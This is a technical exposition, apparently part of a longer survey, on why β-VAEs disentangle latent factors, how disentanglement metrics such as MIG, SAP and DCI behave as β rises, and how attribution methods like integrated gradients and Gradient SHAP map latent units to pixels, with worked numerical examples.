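In this regime the KL penalty depends on the noise only through the product of the $\sigma_j$. For a fixed penalty, reconstruction error is lowest when $\|c_j\|\sigma_j$ is the same for every unit, so units that change the image more get less noise. The remaining error grows with the product of the column lengths $\|c_j\|$. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span. The product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal.

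They illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent values $x$ and $y$ into three outputs, $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. The columns of coefficients for $x$ and $y$ have squared lengths of 50 and 3. If $k$ is the fixed product of the two standard deviations, the noise error is at least $2\sqrt{50\times3}\,k$, or $24.5k$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the minimum error, to $52.4k$. The original columns are nearly orthogonal, and rotating the code by about 5 degrees makes them exactly orthogonal. This lowers the minimum error to $23.2k$, the best any rotation can achieve.

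For nonlinear decoders, the theorem applies to the Jacobian at each image. It is somewhat indirect because the proof holds the error from the means fixed, optimises the noise levels and local rotations instead of the network's weights, and takes the logarithm of each image's noise error. The regime it assumes seems to be common. On dSprites with ten latent units, the simplified penalty stayed within 3 per cent of the real one for the last 90.6 per cent of training.

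Rolínek and colleagues then removed the supposed cause by training a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise, and so a tilted cloud. They compared it with other models on dSprites. They scored disentanglement with a version of the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information the most informative unit carries about a factor than the second most informative unit does. They also measured distance to orthogonality, which is zero when the columns are orthogonal.

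| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| VAE | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 ± 0.15 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 ± 0.14 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 ± 0.03 |

Allowing the noise cloud to tilt removed most of the β-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder, which has no noise. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the ordinary β-VAE scored only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, far from one unit per factor.

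Kumar and Poole reach the same conclusion by solving for the best noise. For a Gaussian decoder with unit variance and Jacobian $J$, the best covariance of the cloud is approximately

$$\Sigma=\Big(I+\tfrac1\beta J^\top J\Big)^{-1}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are the dot products of different columns of $J$. An encoder with independent noise can only have a diagonal $\Sigma$, so training pushes $J^\top J$ towards a diagonal matrix too. Substituting the optimal covariance into the objective gives that of a noise-free autoencoder with an extra penalty on the decoder, $\tfrac\beta2\ln\det(I+\tfrac1\beta J^\top J)$. Kumar and Poole call this implicit regularisation because the noise has the effect of a penalty that isn't written in the original objective.

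The formula also predicts the structure of $J^\top J$ for other kinds of noise. When Kumar and Poole correlated the noise within blocks of two or three units, models of handwritten digits in many cases developed the same blocks in $J^\top J$. The derivation treats the decoder as nearly linear across each cloud, which is most accurate when β is small. In their tests, the approximate objective diverged from the real one as β grew, though the two followed similar trends. For Bernoulli decoders, the usual choice for dSprites, they expect the columns of $J$ to be roughly orthogonal if the decoder fits the images well, but this also requires neglecting the decoder's curvature.

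### Why a higher β should help

None of this explains why β = 4 should work better than β = 1. The theorem of Rolínek and colleagues holds for any β that keeps the model in the polarised regime. In the linear example from the previous section, the best code lines up exactly with the directions of variation at both β = 1 and β = 4, but the penalty for misalignment grows with β. For the directions with variances 9 and 4, rotating the code by 45 degrees lowers the objective by 0.08β nats as long as both units are active, so the penalty is four times as large at β = 4.

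Carl Allen offers another reason in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*. He replaces the approximate covariance formula with an exact one for Gaussian decoders:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[J^\top J-(x-d(z))^\top H\big],$$

where $d(z)$ is the decoder's output and $H$ holds its second derivatives. The average runs over the encoder's cloud. A higher β widens the cloud, so the pressure towards a diagonal matrix covers more of the code space, and neighbouring clouds overlap more. On dSprites, with results averaged over five runs, disentanglement and the diagonality of the derivatives both broadly rose with β when the noise was independent. With correlated noise there was no clear trend.

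Allen also proves that orthogonal columns are not enough for disentanglement, which he takes to require that the density of the data split into independent parts. The length of each column must also depend only on its own unit. Position and scale in dSprites can hardly satisfy this, because moving a large shape changes more pixels than moving a small one. The exact formula also constrains only the average of a sum of two terms, so each term could be far from diagonal at individual points. Allen suggests that this looseness may be why disentanglement in VAEs is so inconsistent.

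Reizinger and colleagues give a different argument in *Embrace the Gap* (2022). As *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) summarizes it, independent noise makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal, and when the decoder's noise is close to zero, the decoder approximately inverts the encoder, so the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal. Since raising β acts like adding decoder noise, this argument fits low values of β better than high ones. Allen reports discrepancies in *Embrace the Gap*. He also criticizes a 2024 work by Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla for dividing the encoder and decoder into linear and nonlinear components, a division he considers not well defined.

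*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tests the role of orthogonality in two experiments. The first adds a preference for orthogonal columns to normalising flows, which are invertible networks that otherwise lack it, and this improves disentanglement. The second replaces the β-VAE's independent noise with a flexible distribution, which removes the preference. The paper concludes that disentanglement depends on combining independence with orthogonality, and that the VAE objective is only one way to get both.

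Other methods choose axes without relying on orthogonality. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the linear transformation of a code that makes its coordinates as independent as possible, which can identify the axes if the factors aren't Gaussian. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applied ICA to the codes of plain autoencoders and got better average scores than specialised disentanglement models, although some of the scores for those models came from an earlier paper. Another method penalises the sum of the absolute values in the decoder Jacobian. If two units each change a different pixel by 1, the sum is 2, and a 45-degree rotation raises it to 2.83. *Mechanistic Independence* cites experiments by Rhodes and Lee in which such a penalty helped break the rotational symmetry, and offers a theoretical justification for it.

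### Small changes to the data can undo it

If β-VAEs succeed because the factors happen to lie along the directions that the noise favours, moving those directions should make β-VAEs fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for $\beta$-VAE Based Architectures*, did this without changing the factors. They trained several β-VAEs on the same data and kept the most disentangled one and the most entangled one. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that would make the entangled code better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes. Finally, they trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, others on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives mean MIG scores over ten seeds.

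| Model | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On the altered images, the β-VAE did about as badly as a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.09 on the original dSprites and 0.06 on the original Shapes3D. PCL, a non-VAE method that learns from the order of images in a sequence, was unaffected, so the factors were still recoverable. The Shapes3D results are more convincing because random noise did no harm there. On dSprites, noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score to 0.14, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the targeted pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues think the noise hid the factors that change the fewest pixels, such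 as orientation.

Zietlow and colleagues also tried other regularisation strengths on Shapes3D. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of the lost disentanglement score, but only once models began to collapse so many units that fewer stayed active than there were factors, and they excluded such runs. They leave open whether photographs and other real data share the convenient structure of these synthetic datasets.

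## How measured disentanglement changes as β rises

Whether a higher β improves disentanglement depends on the score used to measure it. The common scores all compare latent units with known generative factors, but they often disagree, sometimes because they measure different properties.

### Scores that identify a shared factor

Higgins and colleagues proposed a disentanglement score together with the β-VAE. It measures how well a simple classifier can identify which factor stays the same within each pair of images in a set.

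1. Choose a factor at random, for example scale.
2. Generate pairs of images that have the same scale and differ randomly in everything else.
3. Encode both images of each pair and take the absolute difference between their means, separately for each latent unit.
4. Average the differences over all pairs, which gives one number per unit.
5. Repeat this many times, train a linear classifier to name the chosen factor from these numbers, and report its accuracy on new examples.

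If one unit tracks only scale, its average difference is close to zero when the two images in each pair have the same scale. The classifier then only has to learn which unit tracks which factor. With four factors, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

A code that mixes the factors in every unit can also get a high score. Suppose two Gaussian factors $a$ and $b$ have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the two latent units are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. When the pairs share $a$, the average difference is about 1.60 in both units. When they share $b$, it is about 0.80 in both. A linear classifier can separate these cases almost perfectly if it has enough pairs to average over.

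Kim and Mnih found another failure, in which one of their dSprites models ignored orientation but still scored 100 per cent on the four factors. The model encoded only horizontal position, vertical position and scale. When the pairs shared an orientation, none of the three working units had a difference near zero, so the classifier could identify orientation by elimination.

The number of pairs also affects the scores. When Chen and colleagues increased it for 20 trained VAEs, the scores rose, the gaps between models narrowed and the models' ranking changed.

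Kim and Mnih's own score, usually called the FactorVAE score, replaces the linear classifier with a majority vote. It takes a batch of images that share one factor value, divides each unit's mean by that unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset, and finds the unit that varies least across the batch. The vote matches each unit with the factor that the batches most often shared when that unit varied least. The score is the accuracy of this matching on new batches. The mixed code above would score about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because its two rescaled units always vary equally. For the model that ignored orientation, the vote would misclassify every orientation batch.

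### Scores that compare latent units

MIG, the gap between the two units that carry the most information about a factor, comes from Chen and colleagues. They define it as

$$\text{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k)-\max_{j\ne j_k}I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

where $v_k$ is one of $K$ factors, $I$ is mutual information and $j_k$ is the unit that has the most information about $v_k$. The entropy $H(v_k)$ is the most information any unit could have about the factor. For a dSprites factor it is the logarithm of the number of values, so the 32 horizontal positions give ln 32, or 3.47 nats. MIG ranges from 0 to 1.

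The table shows a made-up code with four units and three factors, with all information in nats.

| Factor | Entropy | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Gap | Gap ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 3.47 | 2.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| Scale | 1.79 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| Orientation | 3.69 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

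The MIG is the mean of the last column, 0.45. Orientation adds almost nothing to it because two units carry nearly the same amount of information about orientation. If unit 4 collapsed, the gap for orientation would grow to 1.40 nats and the MIG would rise to 0.57, although the code would contain no more information and probably less. Raising β can therefore improve MIG just by removing duplicate units.

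Chen and colleagues describe dSprites codes with a MIG near 0.2 as still entangled. Near 0.4, the units line up with the factors but rotation remains mixed, and near 0.5 the code looks disentangled. Their best β-VAE scored 0.50. Higher scores are hard to reach because each unit would need very little noise, which the KL term penalizes. The score for orientation is also limited, because an ellipse looks the same after half a turn and no encoder can distinguish the two angles.

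SAP, or separated attribute predictability, also takes the gap between the two best units, but it scores each unit by how well a linear model predicts the factor from that unit alone. For a continuous factor, this score is usually the $R^2$ of a regression. Suppose two units encode the sine and the cosine of an orientation spread evenly between 0 and 2π. Predicting the orientation from the sine gives an $R^2$ of 0.61, while predicting it from the cosine gives an $R^2$ of 0. SAP therefore gives this factor a gap of 0.61, whereas MIG gives it zero because both units are equally informative.

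DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, one trains a model, often an ensemble of decision trees, to predict each factor from all the units, and records how important each unit was for each prediction. A unit scores high on disentanglement if nearly all of its importance is for one factor. If its importance is split 0.9, 0.1 and 0 between three factors, it scores 0.70. The DCI disentanglement score is the average over units, weighted by their importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to factors, so it falls when the importance for one factor is spread over several units. Informativeness is the prediction error.

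According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the Higgins score, the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement measure whether each unit captures one factor, while MIG and SAP measure whether one unit captures each factor. The study also combines the information matrix of one score with the averaging rule of another. Applying the DCI rule to the table above gives 0.74, because both orientation units are specialised. Removing unit 4 lowers this score to 0.71 but raises MIG. Burgess and colleagues' definition of disentanglement is closer to DCI, since it concerns what each unit responds to.

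### The result at β = 4 and attempts to repeat it

Higgins and colleagues found that a β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2 per cent on their disentanglement metric for dSprites, while an ordinary VAE scored 61.6 per cent. They left out the shape factor and, because training was unstable, discarded the worse half of their runs.

Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, using similar fully connected networks and keeping all the runs. The table gives percentage scores for the same four factors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the pixels vary most.

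| Method | Higgins and colleagues | Fil and colleagues, mean | Fil and colleagues, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | not tested | 81.9 ± 2.3 | 81.8 |
| β = 1 | 61.6 ± 0.5 | 82.4 ± 5.8 | 81.4 |
| β = 4 | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 15.8 | 95.2 |
| β = 10 | not tested | 86.9 ± 15.5 | 88.8 |
| PCA | 84.9 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 3.9 | 89.9 |
| ICA | 42.0 ± 10.6 | 83.9 ± 2.2 | 84.1 |

A β of 4 still helped, but the advantage over β = 1 shrank from 38 points to 7 on average, and the results varied far more between runs. PCA scored as well on average as the β-VAE, even though Higgins and colleagues say PCA's directions generally don't align with the factors. This result is a reason to doubt the score as much as the model. When Fil and colleagues included shape, all the scores fell, and the highest mean was 76.8 per cent, at β = 10.

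Convolutional networks brought the four-factor score close to 100 per cent. Fil and colleagues then inspected latent traversals, rows of decoded images made by changing one latent unit while keeping the others fixed. In models with near-perfect scores, generally only two of five units had learned a factor well, and even those might have been entangled. They judged this by eye, but the finding fits the weaknesses described above.

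Fil and colleagues also tried two harder datasets. On Shapes3D, β-VAEs scored very high. On a rendered version of MPI3D, which shows a robotic arm holding an object, the best value was β = 0.1, followed by β = 1. Fil and colleagues suspect that β needs rescaling because the reconstruction loss on this dataset is so large compared with the KL penalty, but a larger reconstruction loss would normally call for a higher β. It is more likely that low values did best because the objects in MPI3D are small, so some factors change only a few pixels, and a β-VAE loses these factors first.

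Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs on dSprites with different values of β and different random starting weights, and ranked them by both the Higgins score and MIG. The two scores mostly agreed on the best models, but MIG fell much faster among lower-ranked models. The model on which they disagreed most ranked above 75 per cent of the others by the Higgins score but only 26 per cent by MIG. Only its scale unit appeared disentangled. Its position units mixed the horizontal and vertical directions, and two units both encoded rotation, turning the shape in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues report that many models with similar scores behaved similarly.

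### How much depends on the random seed

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Researchers who train only a few models can easily mistake a lucky seed for the effect of β. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained 12,600 models, covering six methods (including the β-VAE), six regularisation strengths per method and seven datasets, with 50 seeds for each combination. All the models had ten latent units, the same convolutional architecture and a Bernoulli decoder.

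They then measured how well a model's settings predicted its disentanglement score. On average, the method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. The method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the other 41 per cent came from the seed. In many cases, a good run at a bad strength scored higher than a bad run at a good strength. These figures pool six methods and several scores, so they don't isolate the effect of β in β-VAEs, but they show that a handful of runs at two values of β is weak evidence of its effect.

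Locatello and colleagues found no rule for choosing the regularisation strength that worked across datasets. In one test they picked the best setting using one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time on the same dataset and score, 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and 54.9 per cent when both the dataset and the score changed. Someone who doesn't know the factors can't use a disentanglement score to choose β, and the study found no reliable substitute among quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the ELBO.

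The Higgins score, FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and DCI were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly correlated on other datasets. The Higgins and FactorVAE scores were closely related to each other, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement.

MIG and DCI disentanglement can rank models in opposite orders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compares two Shapes3D models, neither of them a β-VAE, whose traversals look about equally disentangled. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement score of 0.77, while the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94.

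Locatello and colleagues also tested whether higher disentanglement scores had a practical benefit, which was making it easier to learn from few examples. They predicted the factors from each code using 100 labelled images and again using 10,000, and divided the first accuracy by the second. This ratio did not reliably rise with the scores.

### The rise and the fall

Kim and Mnih trained β-VAEs on dSprites with ten seeds per setting. The best model had β = 7, an intermediate value, as they had predicted. Chen and colleagues compared MIG over a range of β values and chose β = 4. They found that at higher values the penalty on information made the latent units less useful.

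In their February 2026 preprint *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei extended the range to β = 256. They trained convolutional β-VAEs with 15 latent units on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D-real (photographs of the robotic arm), using ten seeds and eight values of β starting at 1. On all three datasets, MIG and SAP peaked at intermediate values of β and then fell. The decline was most pronounced on MPI3D-real.

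The rise fits the previous section's account, since a higher β penalises misaligned and redundant units more heavily. The fall comes from how the scores are calculated. A factor's contribution to MIG can't exceed the information its best unit carries about it, divided by the factor's entropy. If the best unit for horizontal position carries only 0.3 nats, that factor contributes at most 0.3/3.47, or 0.09, even if the unit responds to nothing else. A collapsed code scores zero on every factor. A low MIG can therefore mean either that the units mix the factors or that they hardly encode them.

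How soon this happens also depends on how one computes the score. Chen and colleagues measure MIG on sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, while Locatello and colleagues measure it on the means, sorted into 20 bins per unit. A higher β widens the noise, which directly lowers the information in the samples. The means can still vary systematically after shrinking to a small range, so if the bins shrink with them, a nearly collapsed unit can still look informative.

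### A linear model that collapses above β = 1

Vu and colleagues explain the fall with a theorem about a linear model. The image is a matrix times a vector of independent Gaussian factors, plus noise. The encoder multiplies the image by a matrix $B$ and adds its own noise. The decoder is also linear, and it learns a full covariance matrix that describes how large its errors are in every direction of pixel space. In this model, the code loses all information about the factors for any β above 1.

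The core of the proof is short. At any point where training could settle, the equations for the decoder determine its weights and noise in terms of the encoder's. Substituting these into the equation for $B$ leaves

$$B=\frac{B}{\beta},$$

which has no solution except $B=0$ unless β is exactly 1. If one applies the equations repeatedly as update rules, $B$ shrinks by a factor of roughly β each time. At β = 1.1, fifty updates reduce it to about a hundredth of its size.

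Vu and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 100 pixels, five factors and ten latent units, using 50 random starts. Both the update rules and an ordinary gradient-based optimiser reached the collapsed solution once β exceeded 1, and SAP dropped to zero.

In the earlier linear example, which fixed the decoder's noise variance at 0.5, a direction with variance 9 stayed in the code until β reached 18. The result changes when the decoder learns the noise, as a single direction is enough to show. Let $s$ be the variance along the direction and $D$ the mean squared error that remains after reconstruction. Reducing the error from $s$ to $D$ takes $\tfrac12\ln(s/D)$ nats of information, and each nat costs β. A decoder that can learn its noise variance does best to set it equal to $D$, which makes the reconstruction loss $\tfrac12\ln D$ plus a constant. The total cost is then

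$$\tfrac12\ln D+\tfrac\beta2\ln\frac sD=\tfrac\beta2\ln s-\tfrac{\beta-1}{2}\ln D.$$

For β above 1, this loss falls as the error $D$ grows, so it is lowest when $D$ equals $s$, where the code contains no information about this direction. At β = 1 the two terms in $D$ cancel, and the loss is the same however much information the code contains about the direction.

The table compares the two kinds of decoder for $s=9$ and β = 4, leaving out constants that don't affect the choice.

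| | Fixed noise variance of 0.5 | Learned noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Encode nothing, error 9 | 9.00 | 1.10 |
| Encode until the error is 2 | 5.01 | 3.35 |

With fixed noise, the reconstruction loss grows in proportion to the squared error, so leaving a direction out raises the loss a lot. With learned noise, the decoder can set a higher variance for that direction, and the loss grows only with the logarithm of the error. Encoding the direction adds 3.01 nats to the penalty in both cases, but with learned noise the reconstruction loss no longer falls by enough to offset this.

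The theorem depends on the decoder learning a separate noise variance for every direction. Many programs instead learn one variance shared by all pixels, so the theorem no longer implies the collapse. Suppose 100-pixel images have variance 1 along five directions and noise of variance 0.05 along the other 95. At β = 4, if all five directions are encoded, the best shared variance is 0.059 and the error along each of the five is 0.24, so the code keeps most of the variation. Encoding them lowers the total loss by about 10 nats, because reducing the error along five directions allows a smaller noise variance for the whole image.

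The deep networks in Vu and colleagues' experiments had Bernoulli decoders, so they had no noise variance to learn. Their MIG rose before it fell, whereas it would have been zero at every tested β above 1 if the theorem applied to them directly. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the transition is more gradual than in the linear case. The deep results support the general idea that the scores fail as information disappears, but they fit the gradual loss of directions in the fixed-noise example at least as well.

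### Adding weight to reconstruction

To counter the collapse, Vu and colleagues add the expected squared error, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss as another reconstruction term. They call the result a λβ-VAE. The added term doesn't involve the decoder's noise estimate, so the decoder can no longer avoid the penalty for a large error by predicting that the error will be large.

In the model with one direction and learned noise, the error now settles at

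$$D=\frac{\beta-1}{2\lambda}$$

as long as this is below $s$. With λ = 1, the direction of variance 9 stays in the code until β reaches 19. At β = 32, a λ of 4 leaves an error of 3.9, and a λ of 32 leaves 0.48. The extra term moves the collapse to a higher β, but for any fixed λ a large enough β still removes the direction.

For the deep models, Vu and colleagues first trained ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then switched on λ for another 50,000. At high β, positive values of λ improved reconstruction and generally raised or stabilised MIG and SAP. They interpret these results as showing that the pressure to disentangle can be separated from the loss of information.

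It may also be a roundabout way of lowering β. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed noise variance σ², adding λ is exactly equivalent, apart from an overall scale, to training with

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{1+2\lambda\sigma^2}.$$

With σ² = 0.5, β = 32 and λ = 4, the effective β is 6.4. The equivalence is not exact for Bernoulli decoders, because their loss isn't proportional to the squared error, but the extra term still gives reconstruction more weight relative to the penalty. Some of the recovery at high β could occur just because the extra term lowers the effective β towards the intermediate values where the scores peak.

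The method also requires the user to choose two settings instead of one. Vu and colleagues propose choosing them by weighing reconstruction error against MIG, which requires knowing the factors. They acknowledge that keeping information in the code doesn't ensure that the units align with the right factors, since the impossibility theorem still applies.

### Using β in place of a score

These results show that β is an imperfect proxy for disentanglement. Raising β moderately above 1 often increases disentanglement on simple synthetic images, but raising it past the peak decreases disentanglement, and a given model trained at β = 4 can be more entangled than one trained at β = 1. Researchers who vary β to study how disentanglement affects something else should therefore measure disentanglement in every trained model, preferably with one metric for whether each unit captures only one factor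 and another for whether only one unit captures each factor.

An experiment that varies β should also report how many units remain active, because raising β changes the number of active units and the amount of information in the code as well as the units' alignment. If some units collapse, any average over pairs of units may shift, even if the remaining units work exactly as before. This includes comparisons of the pixels that the units depend on.

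## How to measure which pixels a latent unit depends on

Checking whether two latent units depend on the same pixels requires a map for each unit that gives every pixel a score. An encoder map scores each input pixel by how much it contributes to the unit's mean. A decoder map scores each output pixel by how much it changes when the unit changes. The two maps can differ. When Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a unit as attending to part of an image, they are referring to its encoder map, whereas people who judge units by looking at decoded images are relying on the decoder.

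### Encoder maps and decoder maps

Suppose a linear model has two pixels and two latent units, $a$ and $b$. The decoder sets pixel 1 to $a+b$ and pixel 2 to $b$. An encoder that exactly inverts the decoder computes $a$ as pixel 1 minus pixel 2 and copies $b$ from pixel 2.

| Unit | Decoder: effect on pixels 1 and 2 | Encoder: weights on pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| $b$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

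Changing $a$ affects only pixel 1, but the encoder can't compute $a$ from pixel 1 alone, because $b$ affects that pixel too. The units overlap on pixel 1 in the decoder maps and on pixel 2 in the encoder maps.

The encoder and decoder maps differ here because the decoder's columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), aren't orthogonal. In the linear β-VAE described earlier, the columns are orthogonal, so each unit's encoder weights are proportional to its decoder column and the maps agree. The neural networks that Rolínek and colleagues trained on dSprites came closer to orthogonality but didn't reach it, so their encoder and decoder maps could differ.

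The training data also may not determine which pixels the encoder depends on. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the encoder can use either one, or their average, and produce the same codes. The decoder has to reproduce both pixels in any case. Neighbouring pixels in dSprites are equal in most images, so two encoders could produce very similar codes while depending on somewhat different pixels.

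### From the gradient to Gradient SHAP

The simplest encoder map is the gradient, $\partial\mu_j/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the mean of unit $j$ changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. Its main weakness is saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that a network's output may level off once a feature is strong enough, which leaves the gradient close to zero even for pixels that the output depends on heavily.

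Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline image $\bar x$ that stands for missing information, often a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$a_i(\mu_j,x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial \mu_j}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\tau(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\tau.$$

The scores of all the pixels add up to $\mu_j(x)-\mu_j(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the unit's mean on $x$ and its mean on the baseline image $\bar x$. In practice one approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, and can check whether there are enough points by comparing the total of the scores with this difference.

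Gradient SHAP, the method Crabbé and van der Schaar apply to each latent unit, picks points on the path at random. It can also add Gaussian noise ε to the image and draw the baseline from a set of images:

$$a_i(\mu_j,x)=\mathbb E_{\bar x,\epsilon,\tau}\Big[(x_i+\epsilon_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial \mu_j}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\tau(x+\epsilon-\bar x)\big)\Big].$$

Captum, the attribution library they used, calculates Gradient SHAP this way. The result approximates SHAP values, which divide an output among its inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory. The approximation assumes that the input features are independent, which neighbouring pixels clearly aren't. With a single baseline and no noise, Gradient SHAP is a random estimate of integrated gradients.

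A two-pixel example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a unit's mean is

$$\mu=2x_1-x_1^2+x_1x_2,$$

and the image is (1, 0), a white pixel and a black one. The derivatives are $2-2x_1+x_2$ for pixel 1 and $x_1$ for pixel 2, so the gradient at this image is (0, 1). It gives the white pixel no importance, although turning that pixel from black to white raised the mean from 0 to 1. The increase levels off just as the pixel becomes fully white.

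Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses the path of images (τ, 0). Pixel 1 scores $1\times\int_0^1(2-2\tau)\,d\tau=1$, and pixel 2 scores $0\times\int_0^1\tau\,d\tau=0$. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. The resulting map is the reverse of the gradient map.

Gradient SHAP gives the same result on average. Captum draws five random samples per image by default, which gives the score of pixel 1 a standard deviation of 0.26 around its true value of 1. With 500 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.026.

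### What a black baseline leaves out

The black pixel scored zero because integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i-\bar x_i$, whatever the network does. The map changes completely with other baselines.

| Map for the image (1, 0) | Pixel 1 (white) | Pixel 2 (black) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | −1 |
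| Integrated gradients, grey baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | −0.375 |

All of these maps are calculated correctly, but each compares the image with something different. Which pixels a unit depends on therefore has no single answer until the comparison is specified.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem using the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, the method gives blood sugar no importance, even though a level of 0 would be fatal. Similarly, with a black baseline, the method can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale.

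For dSprites, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a black baseline. The black background makes up 93 to 98 per cent of an image on average. Without added noise, it scores exactly zero for every latent unit, so all the maps for an image are confined to the same small shape. The encoder may well use the black pixels around the shape, for example to locate its edge, but a black baseline hides this. Any statistic that compares two units' maps has to account for the overlap this baseline creates.

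The formula in Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper adds noise to the image at which it takes the gradient, but not to the difference $x_i-\bar x_i$, so black pixels still score zero. Captum adds the noise before subtracting the baseline, which can give black pixels small nonzero scores if the noise level is raised from its default of zero.

Every dSprites image contains a shape, so an all-black image never occurs in the dataset. The dim grey shapes on the path from black to the real image never occur either. Training never constrained the encoder on such inputs, so part of each map reflects how the encoder happens to behave on images unlike its training data.

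Other baselines also have problems. A blurred copy of the image is nearly identical to the original far from any edge, so on dSprites it would confine the map to a band around the shape's outline. The image furthest from the original, which for dSprites is its negative, allows every pixel to get a nonzero score, but it can't represent missing information because it contains all the information in the original.

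Expected gradients averages over many baselines, usually other images from the dataset. A black pixel can then get a nonzero attribution when the baseline image is white there. In dSprites this would happen for only about 4 to 14 of every 200 baselines at a typical pixel, so the estimate needs many samples. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also warns that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

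Scores for empty pixels can be informative, though. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) describes a β-TCVAE trained on handwritten digits, in which one latent unit controlled stroke thickness. The unit's encoder map had positive scores on the white strokes and negative scores in the empty areas around them. This makes sense because filling in those areas would make the digit thicker. Integrated gradients with a black baseline could not have shown the negative scores.

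Klein and colleagues also used occlusion, which requires no gradients. It covers a rectangle of the image with a fixed value, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. For the digits, the rectangle was 20 by 20 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, so the maps are coarse. Occlusion still needs a baseline, which is the value that fills the rectangle. They used mid-grey for the digits so that both black and white areas could receive a score.

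### Maps from a convolutional layer

*Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu, Li et al., 2019) computes a map for each latent unit without a baseline. The method uses the encoder's last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map $A_k$ records how strongly a learned pattern is present in each region of the image.

1. Encode the image and sample a code with the reparameterization trick.
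2. For latent unit $i$, calculate the derivative of $z_i$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average these derivatives over the cells of each feature map to get one weight, $\alpha_k$.
4. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative results to zero:

$$M^i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA_k\Big).$$

Suppose there are two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 scores 0.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which is set to 0.

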